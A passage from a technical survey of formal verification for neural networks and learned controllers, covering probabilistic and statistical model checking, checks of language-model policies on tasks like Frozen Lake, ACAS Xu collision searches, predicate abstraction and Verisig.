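The procedure can check an existing network, but Tao and colleagues use it to design new ones. They treat the blocks as unknown functions and apply the tableau in the same way. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for input-output values that make all comparisons on a branch true. If there are none, the search goes back to the last "or". A solution specifies what each block must output for certain input vectors. Tao and colleagues train each block separately to produce these outputs, then retrain the whole network on ordinary data.

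The experiments in this work don't prove robustness or consistency, although the survey lists it as model checking for both. The specifications cover only sampled inputs, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on the data can undo what the solver established. They evaluated the finished networks by testing.

The robustness experiments used MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. Each specification required the network to give the same output for one image and 100 random variations of it, although flipping up to four pixels can produce about 4.1 million variations. Averaged over 30 images and one to four flipped pixels, the share of random perturbations that changed the output fell by 43%, 22% and 17% for three network designs. Their accuracy fell by 1.3, 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points.

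The fairness experiments used UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The fairness score is the share of test cases in which changing the person's recorded sex or race leaves the prediction unchanged.

| Network | Attribute | Fairness before | Fairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | sex | 92.91% | 99.94% | 80.12% | 74.53% |
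| F1 | race | 92.92% | 100% | 80.12% | 74.54% |
| F2 | sex | 95.68% | 97.83% | 79.88% | 75.71% |
| F2 | race | 94.64% | 98.47% | 79.88% | 75.18% |
| F3 | sex | 89.67% | 99.83% | 78.13% | 74.48% |
| F3 | race | 89.16% | 98.27% | 78.13% | 74.09% |

The solver took between 90 seconds and four minutes per network. The large gain in fairness may have come largely from the new networks ignoring their inputs. About three quarters of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be about 75% accurate and perfectly fair. None of the new networks is much more accurate than that, and most are slightly less accurate. Counting how often they predict the higher income would show whether they are ignoring their inputs.

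## Probabilistic model checking: how likely a violation is

Most of the checks described so far determine only whether a violation is possible. For a robot whose motors occasionally fail, a violation is almost always possible, so an engineer needs to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability, and its statistical variant estimates it.

### Markov chains, decision processes and PCTL

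A Markov chain is a transition system in which every step has a probability. P(s, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows state s, and the probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices to a Markov chain. In each state an agent picks one of the available actions, and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The MDP does not specify which action the agent picks. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one choice per state.

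A policy is a rule for picking actions, and a neural controller is one example. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), it turns the MDP into a Markov chain with

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′)

When the network always picks the action with the highest score, only one term of the sum remains.

The formula can also account for noise inside the policy. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) applied it to policies that run as quantum circuits, whose measurements are random and whose hardware makes errors. Random bit flips consistently made these policies worse, but a small amount of amplitude damping, a type of noise in which the circuit loses energy, sometimes improved them.

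Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) states properties of such models by putting a bound on the probability of a temporal formula. For example,

P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

means that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot reaches its goal without colliding on the way. Model checkers can also compute the probability itself. If the choices in an MDP are still open, they compute the largest and the smallest probability that any policy can achieve.

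### The example loop with noise

Suppose the bit that the example network feeds back flips with probability 0.1. From (+,+,+), the loop stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to (−,+,+) with probability 0.1. After that, the − reaches x₃ in two more steps, whatever else flips. Let p(T) be the probability of a bad state within T steps from (+,+,+). Then p(2) = 0, and for larger T

p(T) = 0.9 · p(T − 1) + 0.1

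The solution is p(T) = 1 − 0.9^(T−2), because the loop avoids the bad state only if none of the first T − 2 steps flips the bit. At T = 12 this is about 0.65, whereas the same loop without noise never reached the bad state.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the model checker solves a system of linear equations with one unknown x_s per state:

- x_s = 1 if s is bad.
- x_s = 0 if no run from s can reach a bad state.
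- x_s = Σ P(s, s′) · x_s′ in all other cases, where the sum covers all successors s′.

The second rule is needed because a harmless state that only leads back to itself would otherwise give the equation x = x, which any number solves. For the noisy loop, x = 0.9x + 0.1, so x = 1 and the loop is certain to reach a bad state eventually. If each step from (+,+,+) also shut the loop down safely with probability 0.1, the equation would be x = 0.8x + 0.1, and x would be 0.5.

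A similar equation gives E, the average number of steps until the first bad state. After one step, the loop is either back at the start, with probability 0.9, or two steps from the bad state, with probability 0.1, so E = 1 + 0.9E + 0.1 · 2, which gives E = 12.

An event can have probability 1 without happening on every run. A run in which the bit never flips is possible, and it never reaches a bad state, so the temporal formula "eventually bad" fails. But that run has probability 0, so the PCTL property P≥1 (F bad) holds.

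For an MDP, the third equation takes the maximum or the minimum over the actions:

x_s = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x_s′

These are known as Bellman equations. Suppose the bit can travel at each step through one of two channels, one that flips it with probability 0.1 and one that flips it with probability 0.01. Within 12 steps, the worst policy reaches a bad state with probability 0.65 and the best with probability 0.096. The probability for every other policy lies in between. Storm solves such equations numerically, so its answers are accurate to within a small error.

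### Checking a network state by state

Once a network has fixed the choices, much of the MDP may be out of reach. The tool COOL-MC therefore builds the chain on the fly:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Run the network on the state to find out which action it picks.
3. Add the possible successors of this action, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until there are none left.
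5. Pass the finished chain to Storm.

COOL-MC runs the network once per reachable state and uses only its output, so the size of the network affects only the time per run, as with the enumeration of rounded inputs for ACAS Xu. However, the method requires a model of the environment with a finite and manageable number of states.

Because COOL-MC only needs an action for each state, the policy can be a large language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) tested five small open models this way in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their program prompts the model with the current state, the rules and a request for a one-word answer such as "LEFT", then translates the answer into an action. If the answer is unusable, the program can use a default action. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

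One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, a 4-by-4 grid with four holes. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a frisbee in the bottom right. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The edges block any move off the grid.

A network trained for the task fell into the water with probability 0.18. Four of the five language models fell in with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98. This is barely better than picking directions at random, for which solving the linear equations gives a probability of 0.986.

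The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had probability 0. Its chain contained only four states and ten transitions, which is possible only if the model always answers "UP", because any other answer in the top row could take the agent into the second row. With "UP", the agent stays in the top row, where it can slip sideways but can't move up. Each of the two corner squares then has two possible successors and each of the two squares between them has three, which makes ten transitions.

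Mistral therefore never falls into the water, but it never reaches the frisbee either. It still ranks above the trained network if the only property checked is the probability of reaching the water. The until formula ¬water U frisbee reverses this ranking because it requires reaching the frisbee without falling into the water first. Mistral satisfies it with probability 0, and the trained network with probability 0.82 if its runs always end at either the frisbee or the water. No policy can do better than about 0.822.

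In a second task, a taxi had to avoid running out of fuel, and three of the five models ran out with probability 1. In a simplified stock market, Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 0.15, and three other models did so with probability 0. The same caution applies to these zeros, because a trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt.

The check of the remaining model, DeepSeek-R1, timed out after five hours. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it had already taken more than four hours on Frozen Lake, where the chain has 17 states. The other models needed at most 14 seconds there. Storm takes negligible time on chains of this size, so almost all the time goes into waiting for the models' answers.

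The results are exact for the given prompt and seed. Different wording could produce a different policy, which would need a new check.

### Policies that language models write as weights

One can ask a language model to write a small network that makes the decisions, instead of asking it what to do in every state. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the code of the MDP, the property and the shape of the network. The language model then writes all the weights as numbers, without training the network.

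This is feasible because ReLU networks can express rules exactly. For a whole number f, the difference

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. If g₁, …, gₘ are values of this kind, then ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)) is 1 exactly when all of them are 1. A rule such as "if the fuel is at least 3 and the row is at least 2, turn left" therefore takes only a few neurons.

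COOL-MC checks the finished network. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and some of the network's decisions, then edits the weights. In 18 runs on three tasks, every network achieved the best possible probability (0.822 on Frozen Lake) at the first attempt.

The difference from the 2025 results is striking, but it doesn't measure only progress in the models, because the newer ones saw the complete MDP and could plan a whole policy, whereas the older ones had to answer one state at a time with a single word. Gross also cannot rule out that the models had seen these well-known tasks during training.

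A harder task shows why the check is necessary. A taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1 (¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2)

One network satisfied the until formula with probability 1, although it picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the network to match a list of optimal actions, which raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1.

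Accuracy gives every state equal weight, including states that the taxi never visits. A single wrong action on the taxi's route can violate the property.

The networks did not always generalise either. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with probability 1 and checked them on three jobs. Four again succeeded with probability 1, and the other two succeeded with probability 0.

### Generated text as a Markov chain

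In the Frozen Lake experiments, the environment was random but the language model was deterministic. When a model samples its output, the text is random too, and Spieker and colleagues check the resulting chain. Each step adds to the text, so the chain has no cycles and the model checker can compute all probabilities in one backward pass from the finished texts.

The full chain would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 53 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. The program therefore removes unlikely branches and records how much probability it has removed:

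- If the next token has a probability below 0.5%, its probability goes to a state called "low probability", where the run ends.
- If a whole text has a probability below 1 in 10,000, it goes to the same state.
- A text that violates the required format goes to a state called "invalid".
- A text that is still unfinished after 20 tokens goes to a state called "truncated".

Let φ be a property of finished texts, P_M(φ) its true probability under the model, and P_D(φ) its probability in the reduced chain. Spieker and colleagues prove that

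P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low probability) + P_D(truncated)

The first inequality holds because every text that remains in the chain keeps its original probability. The second covers the worst case, in which every text the program removed would have satisfied φ. The invalid texts do not count towards the upper bound because no continuation can make them valid.

The first experiment used a small GPT-2 model that reads six features of a part and lists the operations needed to manufacture it. The developers had trained eight versions of the model on different shares of the 7,840 possible parts. A plan should begin with one operation that gives the part its shape, continue with operations that remove material, and end with finishing. The last column below shows the share of test parts for which the model is proven to follow this order with a probability of at least 0.90.

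| Training share | Accuracy | Probability of a complete, valid plan (lower bound) | Parts with reliable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |

Accuracy is the same from 15% upwards because it depends only on the plan the model produces by always taking the most likely token. The chain shows how much probability the model may assign to other plans.

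The theorem gives useful bounds only when the model is fairly certain. For the version trained on 70% of the parts, the average probability of a complete, valid plan lies between 0.974 and 1. For the version trained on 1%, it lies between 0.128 and 0.991, a range that rules out very little.

Spieker and colleagues tried to narrow the interval by restoring the most probable of the removed branches. After five rounds, the median probability in the low-probability state fell from 4.8% to 3.5% for the 30% version, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the 1% version.

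A lower bound of zero on the probability of a violation also doesn't prove that there are no violations. From the 10% version upwards, none of the remaining plans had its operations in the wrong order, but some of the removed plans might. For the 70% version, the theorem limits their probability to 2.6% on average. The 1% version did produce a counterexample, a plan with a probability of 0.35% that starts with grinding, which is a finishing operation.

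The second experiment used a model with 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens that writes molecules as strings of characters. The program checked 200 short beginnings of strings, using a chemistry library to test whether each finished string described a possible molecule. The chains had 13,150 states on average, and each took about nine minutes to build and check.

For 110 of the beginnings, the chain contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, complete strings had an average probability of 24.8% and the valid molecules among them 8.4%, so about two thirds of the probability on complete strings belonged to impossible molecules. These figures exclude the removed branches, which contain up to three quarters of the probability, so by the theorem the true average for valid molecules could be as high as 84%.

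### Continuous states: grouping them into boxes

COOL-MC cannot list the states of a pendulum, whose angle and velocity are real numbers. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore group the states into boxes, such as all angles between 0 and 0.1 combined with all velocities between 0.2 and 0.3. Their method works as follows:

1. Cover the initial states with boxes.
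2. Split each box until the network picks the same action everywhere in each part.
3. For each part and each possible outcome of the action, compute a box that contains all the next states.
4. Continue for k steps, and count any box that touches a failure state as a failure.

The network has already fixed every action, but the result is still an MDP because the real state could be in any part of a box, which leaves a choice between the parts. The model checker PRISM computes the highest failure probability over all these choices. This is an upper bound on the real probability because it assumes the state is in the worst part of the box at every step.

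Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on two tasks, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. There was a 0.2 probability that each action would run twice by mistake. They could check seven steps. Checking the pendulum took about 50 minutes and up to 225,000 boxes, and checking the cart took about 30 minutes and up to 75,000 boxes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, which proves that the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps.

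Some networks choose their actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) groups similar states into boxes and labels each transition with an interval of probabilities. Within one box, for example, the probability of braking might range from 0.3 to 0.5. The model checker assumes the worst value in each interval to bound the probability of a violation. To keep the bound useful, the program splits a box until every interval is narrower than a chosen limit. Bacci and Parker also tried octagons, which fit the groups of similar states more closely than boxes.

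In one task, a cruise controller must not hit the car ahead within seven steps. To save time, the program can merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

| Shape | Widest interval allowed | Merging | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
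| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |

The comparison implies that the controller was the same in every row. If so, its failure probability is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 comes almost entirely from the coarse grouping. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a controller is dangerous. In another task, a bouncing ball, the bound over 20 steps was 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons at the same settings.

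### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

Statistical model checking estimates the probability p of a violation from simulations, without building the state space. A program simulates the system N times, with the network choosing the actions and a random number generator determining the outcomes. The estimate p̂ is the fraction of runs that violate the property.

The number of runs depends on the permitted error ε and the permitted chance δ of a larger error. Let X be 1 if a run violates the property and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

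Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λNε) · (E[e^(λ(X−p))])ᴺ

Because X lies between 0 and 1, the expected value in brackets is at most e^(λ²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−λNε + Nλ²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). The same bound applies to errors in the other direction, so

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives

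N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

The formula does not include the number of states or the size of the network. These affect only the time per run, and the program has to store little more than the current state and a count. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method easily handles models with billions of states.

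Sampling also works for a single pass through a network. The BDD-based tool described earlier found by counting that a network misclassified 17.6% of the 15.7 billion images around a handwritten 1. A random sample of 18,445 of these images would probably have given a figure within one percentage point of that.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) calls the formula the Okamoto bound and criticises it as inefficient. The bound has to hold for every possible p, including values near one half, which need the most runs. A popular alternative approximates the error by a normal distribution, but the resulting intervals can be too narrow. For example, if 100 runs contain no violation, the textbook version gives an interval from 0 to 0, even though violations may still be possible.

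### Racetrack

In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) applied sampling to networks that drive a car around a track. The track, called Racetrack, is a grid with walls, and a state is the car's position and velocity. At each step the network chooses how to accelerate, but with some probability the choice has no effect. According to the project's website (Perspicuous Computing, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*), the developers trained the network to reach the goal as often as possible and crash as rarely as possible.

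The statistical model checker uses the network as a black box to pick the actions. Repeating the estimate from different starting points produces a map of where on the track the network is dangerous. Some networks were highly unsafe even though the usual measures of training success had not revealed it.

Gros and colleagues also compared the networks with the best possible policy, which they computed by model-checking the MDP without a network. This comparison separates the risk the network causes from the risk no driver could avoid. It only works for tracks of moderate size because it needs the full state space.

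The method still needs an executable model of the task, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. But the model doesn't have to be a grid. In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Zarei, Wang and Pajic used sampling to check controllers for a car on a hill, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

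### Rare violations and open choices

No number of sampled runs can prove that a violation is impossible. As with the random words in a PAC test, the probability that N runs all miss a violation of probability p is (1 − p)ᴺ. After 18,445 runs without a violation, p is below about 0.00016 with 95% confidence. Those runs would probably miss a violation with a probability of one in a million. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing such a violation at least once.

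Estimating such a small probability to within 10% of its true value takes even more runs, about 184 trillion by the formula above. A calculation suited to small probabilities reduces this to roughly 400 million, which may be feasible for a simple simulation but not for a language model that needs minutes per answer.

Sampling also requires every choice to have a probability. The network supplies probabilities for its own actions, but the actions of other drivers, for example, may be impossible to describe with probabilities. D'Argenio and colleagues note that many tools then choose uniformly at random. In the example with the two channels, a uniform choice would flip the bit with probability 0.055 per step and lead to a bad state within 12 steps with probability 0.43, well below the worst case of 0.65.

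D'Argenio and colleagues instead sample whole strategies. They store each strategy in almost no memory, as a 32-bit number that a hash function turns into a choice for every state. The program can estimate how bad the worst sampled strategy is, but it cannot guarantee in finite time that no other strategy is worse.

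## Hybrid methods: combining enumeration with symbolic sets, and continuous systems

A hybrid method combines explicit and symbolic techniques. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete changes, like a car that accelerates smoothly but changes gear in jumps. Hybrid methods can also check systems with no continuous motion, and other methods can check hybrid systems.

Combining enumeration with symbolic sets suits neural controllers. Running a network on one input is easy, but reasoning about all its inputs at once is hard. A vehicle has infinitely many possible positions, so they cannot all be enumerated, but a simple equation can often describe how a whole set of them changes. A hybrid method can therefore enumerate the network's decisions and use symbolic sets for the vehicle's motion.

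### Working backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) used this combination to check whole encounters between two aircraft. Earlier work on the ACAS Xu networks had mostly checked single advisories. A network can pass such a check by always advising a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, yet still advise turning the wrong way or change its advice a few seconds later. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes the same limitation for learned controllers in general.

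In the full system, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network gives a new advisory every second. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. They count as colliding if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

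Bak and Tran round the state of the two aircraft, whereas Jia and Rinard rounded the network's inputs. The rounded state consists of five whole numbers: two for the relative position, one for the heading and two for the speeds. All states that round to the same five numbers form a cell and get the same advisory, so a single run of the network determines the advisory for infinitely many states. Between advisories the turn rate is constant, which makes the motion linear. To find where the aircraft were one second earlier, the program multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. It can apply this matrix to a whole polytope, a set bounded by flat faces, and the result is again a polytope.

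The search then runs backwards:

1. Cover all collision states with small polytopes, each with a particular last advisory.
2. For one polytope, compute the set of states one second earlier from which that advisory leads into it.
3. List the cells that overlap this earlier set. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network on every cell, and keep the cells where it gives the required advisory.
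4. If a kept cell lies beyond the 60,760-foot range, report a path from a permitted start to a collision.
5. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the parts of the set that lie in the kept cells. Stop when there are none left.

Step 2 is symbolic and step 3 is explicit. Searching backwards avoids exploring the many encounters in which the aircraft never come close. It also needs no limit on the number of steps, because it ends when no predecessors remain.

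In the first attempt, the cells were 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide. Covering the collision states took 1,267,200 polytopes, one for each combination of the following: 4 squares for the position, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 cases for the vertical motion. The program usually found a collision in less than a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

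A collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed the collisions from the same starting states with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path. If a replay ends safely, the program halves the cells and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision, although in the worst case the cells might have to shrink to the precision of the computer's numbers.

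Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again with smaller cells. The program checked 3.7 million polytopes in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. It did find a real collision at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

The proof covers only the rounded system and checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods for enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found do not depend on either restriction.

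Random simulation found some collisions but missed the unusual ones. Among 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, there were 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, the highest speed of the aircraft itself in any collision was 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

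Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of a simpler collision-avoidance system, which had taken 227 processor hours for one fixed pair of speeds. Their method took 60.6 seconds for the same speeds and larger networks. If all 128 virtual processors were busy, that is about 2.2 processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the earlier analysis's processor time.

### Coarse models and spurious counterexamples

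Rounding every variable is feasible for five variables but not for many more. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) instead starts with a very coarse model and adds detail only where a check has failed:

1. Choose a few predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state, and group together all states that agree on them.
2. Let one group step to another if at least one state in the first can step to at least one state in the second.
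3. If no path leads from an initial group to a bad one, report that the system is safe. This is correct because every real run follows some path through the groups.
4. If there is such a path, look for a real run that follows it. If one exists, report it as a violation. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, so add predicates that rule it out and return to step 2.

Suppose the example loop starts at (+,+,+), and the first model distinguishes only x₃ = + from x₃ = −. The good group, x₃ = +, contains (+,−,+), which steps to a bad state, so the model has a path from good to bad. The real loop stays at (+,+,+), so this counterexample is spurious. Since x₃ becomes − exactly when x₂ was − one step earlier, the program adds the predicate x₂ = +.

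The initial group now consists of (+,+,+) and (−,+,+). The state (−,+,+) steps to (−,−,+), whose group leads to a bad state. This path is also spurious, and ruling it out requires the predicate x₁ = +. The initial group then contains only (+,+,+) and leads only to itself, which proves that the loop is safe.

In this tiny system, the final model distinguishes all eight states, so it is no longer coarse. But if the loop had a hundred more variables that did not influence x₁, x₂ or x₃, the program would never have needed to process them.

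### Policy predicate abstraction

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups states in this way for networks that choose actions in planning problems. In one problem, the network moves blocks between stacks, moves can fail, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. The states consist of whole numbers, and the predicates are linear conditions on these numbers, such as x ≥ 3 or x ≤ y.

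The program enumerates the groups reachable from the start. For each group A, action a and possible next group B, a solver decides whether the network picks a in some state of A from which a can lead to B. Each query needs only one copy of the network, unlike a bounded check of many steps.

Marabou can solve such problems quickly, but it treats the variables as real numbers. If it finds no solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If it returns a solution with, for example, x = 2.5, the program runs Marabou again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3, and continues until it has found a whole-number solution or ruled one out. This was much faster than giving the exact problem to the general SMT solver Z3.

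The running time depends heavily on the number of predicates. Having few predicates makes the groups large and each question hard for the solver, while having many creates too many groups. With an intermediate number, checking a system controlled by a network could even be faster than checking the same system with all actions allowed, because the network leads to far fewer states.

Vinzent and colleagues compared grouping states with enumerating concrete states and running bounded checks. Enumeration took less than a second on a small racing problem but ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory on every other problem. The bounded checks got no further than seven steps in 12 hours, except on the racing problem. Grouping proved the block-moving networks safe from every permitted start, and a network for a sliding-tile puzzle safe from 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states, but a person had to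 choose the predicates.

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this choice with CEGAR. With a neural network, a counterexample can also be spurious because the network picks a different action in the real run than the path requires. Suppose a path requires the action "left" in the group of states with x between 0 and 10, but the real run reaches x = 3, where the network picks "right". The path was in the model only because the network picks "left" at x = 7. The program therefore adds the predicate x < 7, which separates the two states. It also traces this condition back along the path to the start, so that the model can distinguish starting states that lead to each side.

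The program tests only one real run for each counterexample, so it can miss a true violation in another run that follows the same path. Later refinements make up for this, and because there are finitely many states, the procedure must eventually give the correct answer.

Of the 27 networks tested, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, the tool proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe within 12 hours per network. The other 7 remained undecided. The safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours.

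Vinzent and colleagues gave the same problems to six algorithms in the model checker nuXmv, and none of them proved any network safe. One of the six, IC3, finished none of the 27 checks, even though each of its queries covers only one step. nuXmv received each network as ordinary constraints, so the results are little evidence of how IC3 would perform with a solver designed for networks. On the six unsafe networks, nuXmv was faster on three and slower on the other three. All the violations were at most four steps long, which suits bounded search.

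*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilities by computing a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state. For one network that moves four blocks, the bounds are 0.37 and 0.41. The tool finished 16 of 32 cases, and in 10 of these the lower bound was at least 0.95, so those networks are almost certain to fail from the worst starting state. General probabilistic model checkers finished only one case. Some of the tool's unfinished cases still had bounds of 0.1 and 1, which are too far apart to be of much use.

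### Verisig: a network as a hybrid automaton

Policy predicate abstraction relies on whole-number states, but physical systems change continuously. A hybrid automaton is the usual model for those that also switch between modes. In each of its finitely many modes, differential equations describe how the variables change. Conditions called guards determine when the system may switch modes, and a switch can reset some variables. For example, a thermostat has one mode for heating on and another for heating off. The temperature follows a different equation in each mode, and the guards are the temperatures at which the heating switches.

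Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, showed that a neural network can be written as a hybrid automaton too. Their method is for networks with the sigmoid activation function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose derivative is σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)). Fix x and let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(x), and by the chain rule

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g)

Solving this equation from g = 0.5 over one unit of time therefore gives σ(x). For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. This time is artificial and unrelated to the motion of the controlled system.

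Each hidden layer becomes a mode in which all its neurons follow their equations until t = 1. The automaton then switches to the next mode, computes the next layer's weighted sums from the neurons' values at t = 1, and resets the neurons to 0.5 and the clock to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output. A similar equation exists for the hyperbolic tangent.

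The translation is exact and puts the network and the physical system into the same form, so an existing tool for hybrid systems can analyse the whole loop. That analysis usually has to approximate. According to *Case Study* (2019), which verifies a racing car with a neural controller, the problem of determining which states a hybrid system can reach is undecidable except in special cases such as linear systems. Ivanov and colleagues used the tool Flow*, which describes the reachable states by polynomials plus an interval for the error.

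Ivanov and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to get up a hill. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses some each time it uses the engine. The property to prove was that it scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The network acts very differently at different positions, which makes the approximation too loose, so they divided the range into 13 parts. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them in about three hours in total.

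The proof failed on the last part, from −0.6 to −0.59, which does not by itself show a violation. Ivanov and colleagues then simulated the car from −0.6 and found a real violation, with a score of 88. They suspect that training had rarely started from there.

In a second test, a network flew a simplified quadrotor with six state variables along a planned route. Flow* proved in 16 checks, each taking between 11 minutes and an hour, that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its route and so hits no obstacles.

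### Why an over-approximation cannot show a violation by itself

Flow* computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some others. If this set contains no forbidden states, the real system cannot reach one. If it contains some, they may all be unreachable, so the result is inconclusive unless the whole set lies inside the forbidden region, in which case the real system does reach forbidden states.

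The extra states accumulate because each step starts from the approximate result of the previous one. One cause is the shape used to describe the sets. Suppose a program describes every set by an upright square, and the system rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright square around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, so after ten steps the computed set is 32 times too wide, although the real set has not grown. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

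Another cause is lost information about how quantities are related. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller always sets u = −x, so the next state is exactly 0. If the program stores only that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, it computes a range of −2 to 2 for x + u, and the range doubles at every step. This can happen whenever a tool analyses the network and the physical system separately.

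Some tools therefore use an over-approximation only to narrow the search. In *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025), the controller is an ordinary program, and neural networks model the physical system and the safety requirement. If the program can take k paths at each step, there are k^H possible sequences of paths over H steps. The tool computes bounds for whole groups of sequences, discards those that are certainly safe, and searches the rest for a concrete violation. Tsujio and colleagues report that this shortened the search by up to 98%.

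### Branch and bound over the whole loop

The most recent of these methods tries to keep the relations between steps. CLIPPER, the algorithm presented in *Closing the Loop* in September 2026, adapts a technique that dedicated neural network verifiers use for a single pass:

1. Write T steps of the loop as one large graph, in which copies of the network alternate with the equations of motion.
2. Enclose every nonlinear part between two linear functions, and use these to compute bounds on the states at each step.
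3. If the bounds satisfy the property, this part of the problem is done. If a concrete violation turns up, report it.
4. Otherwise split the problem in two, and return to step 2 for each half. A split can separate the two cases of a ReLU neuron or halve the range of a state variable at any step.

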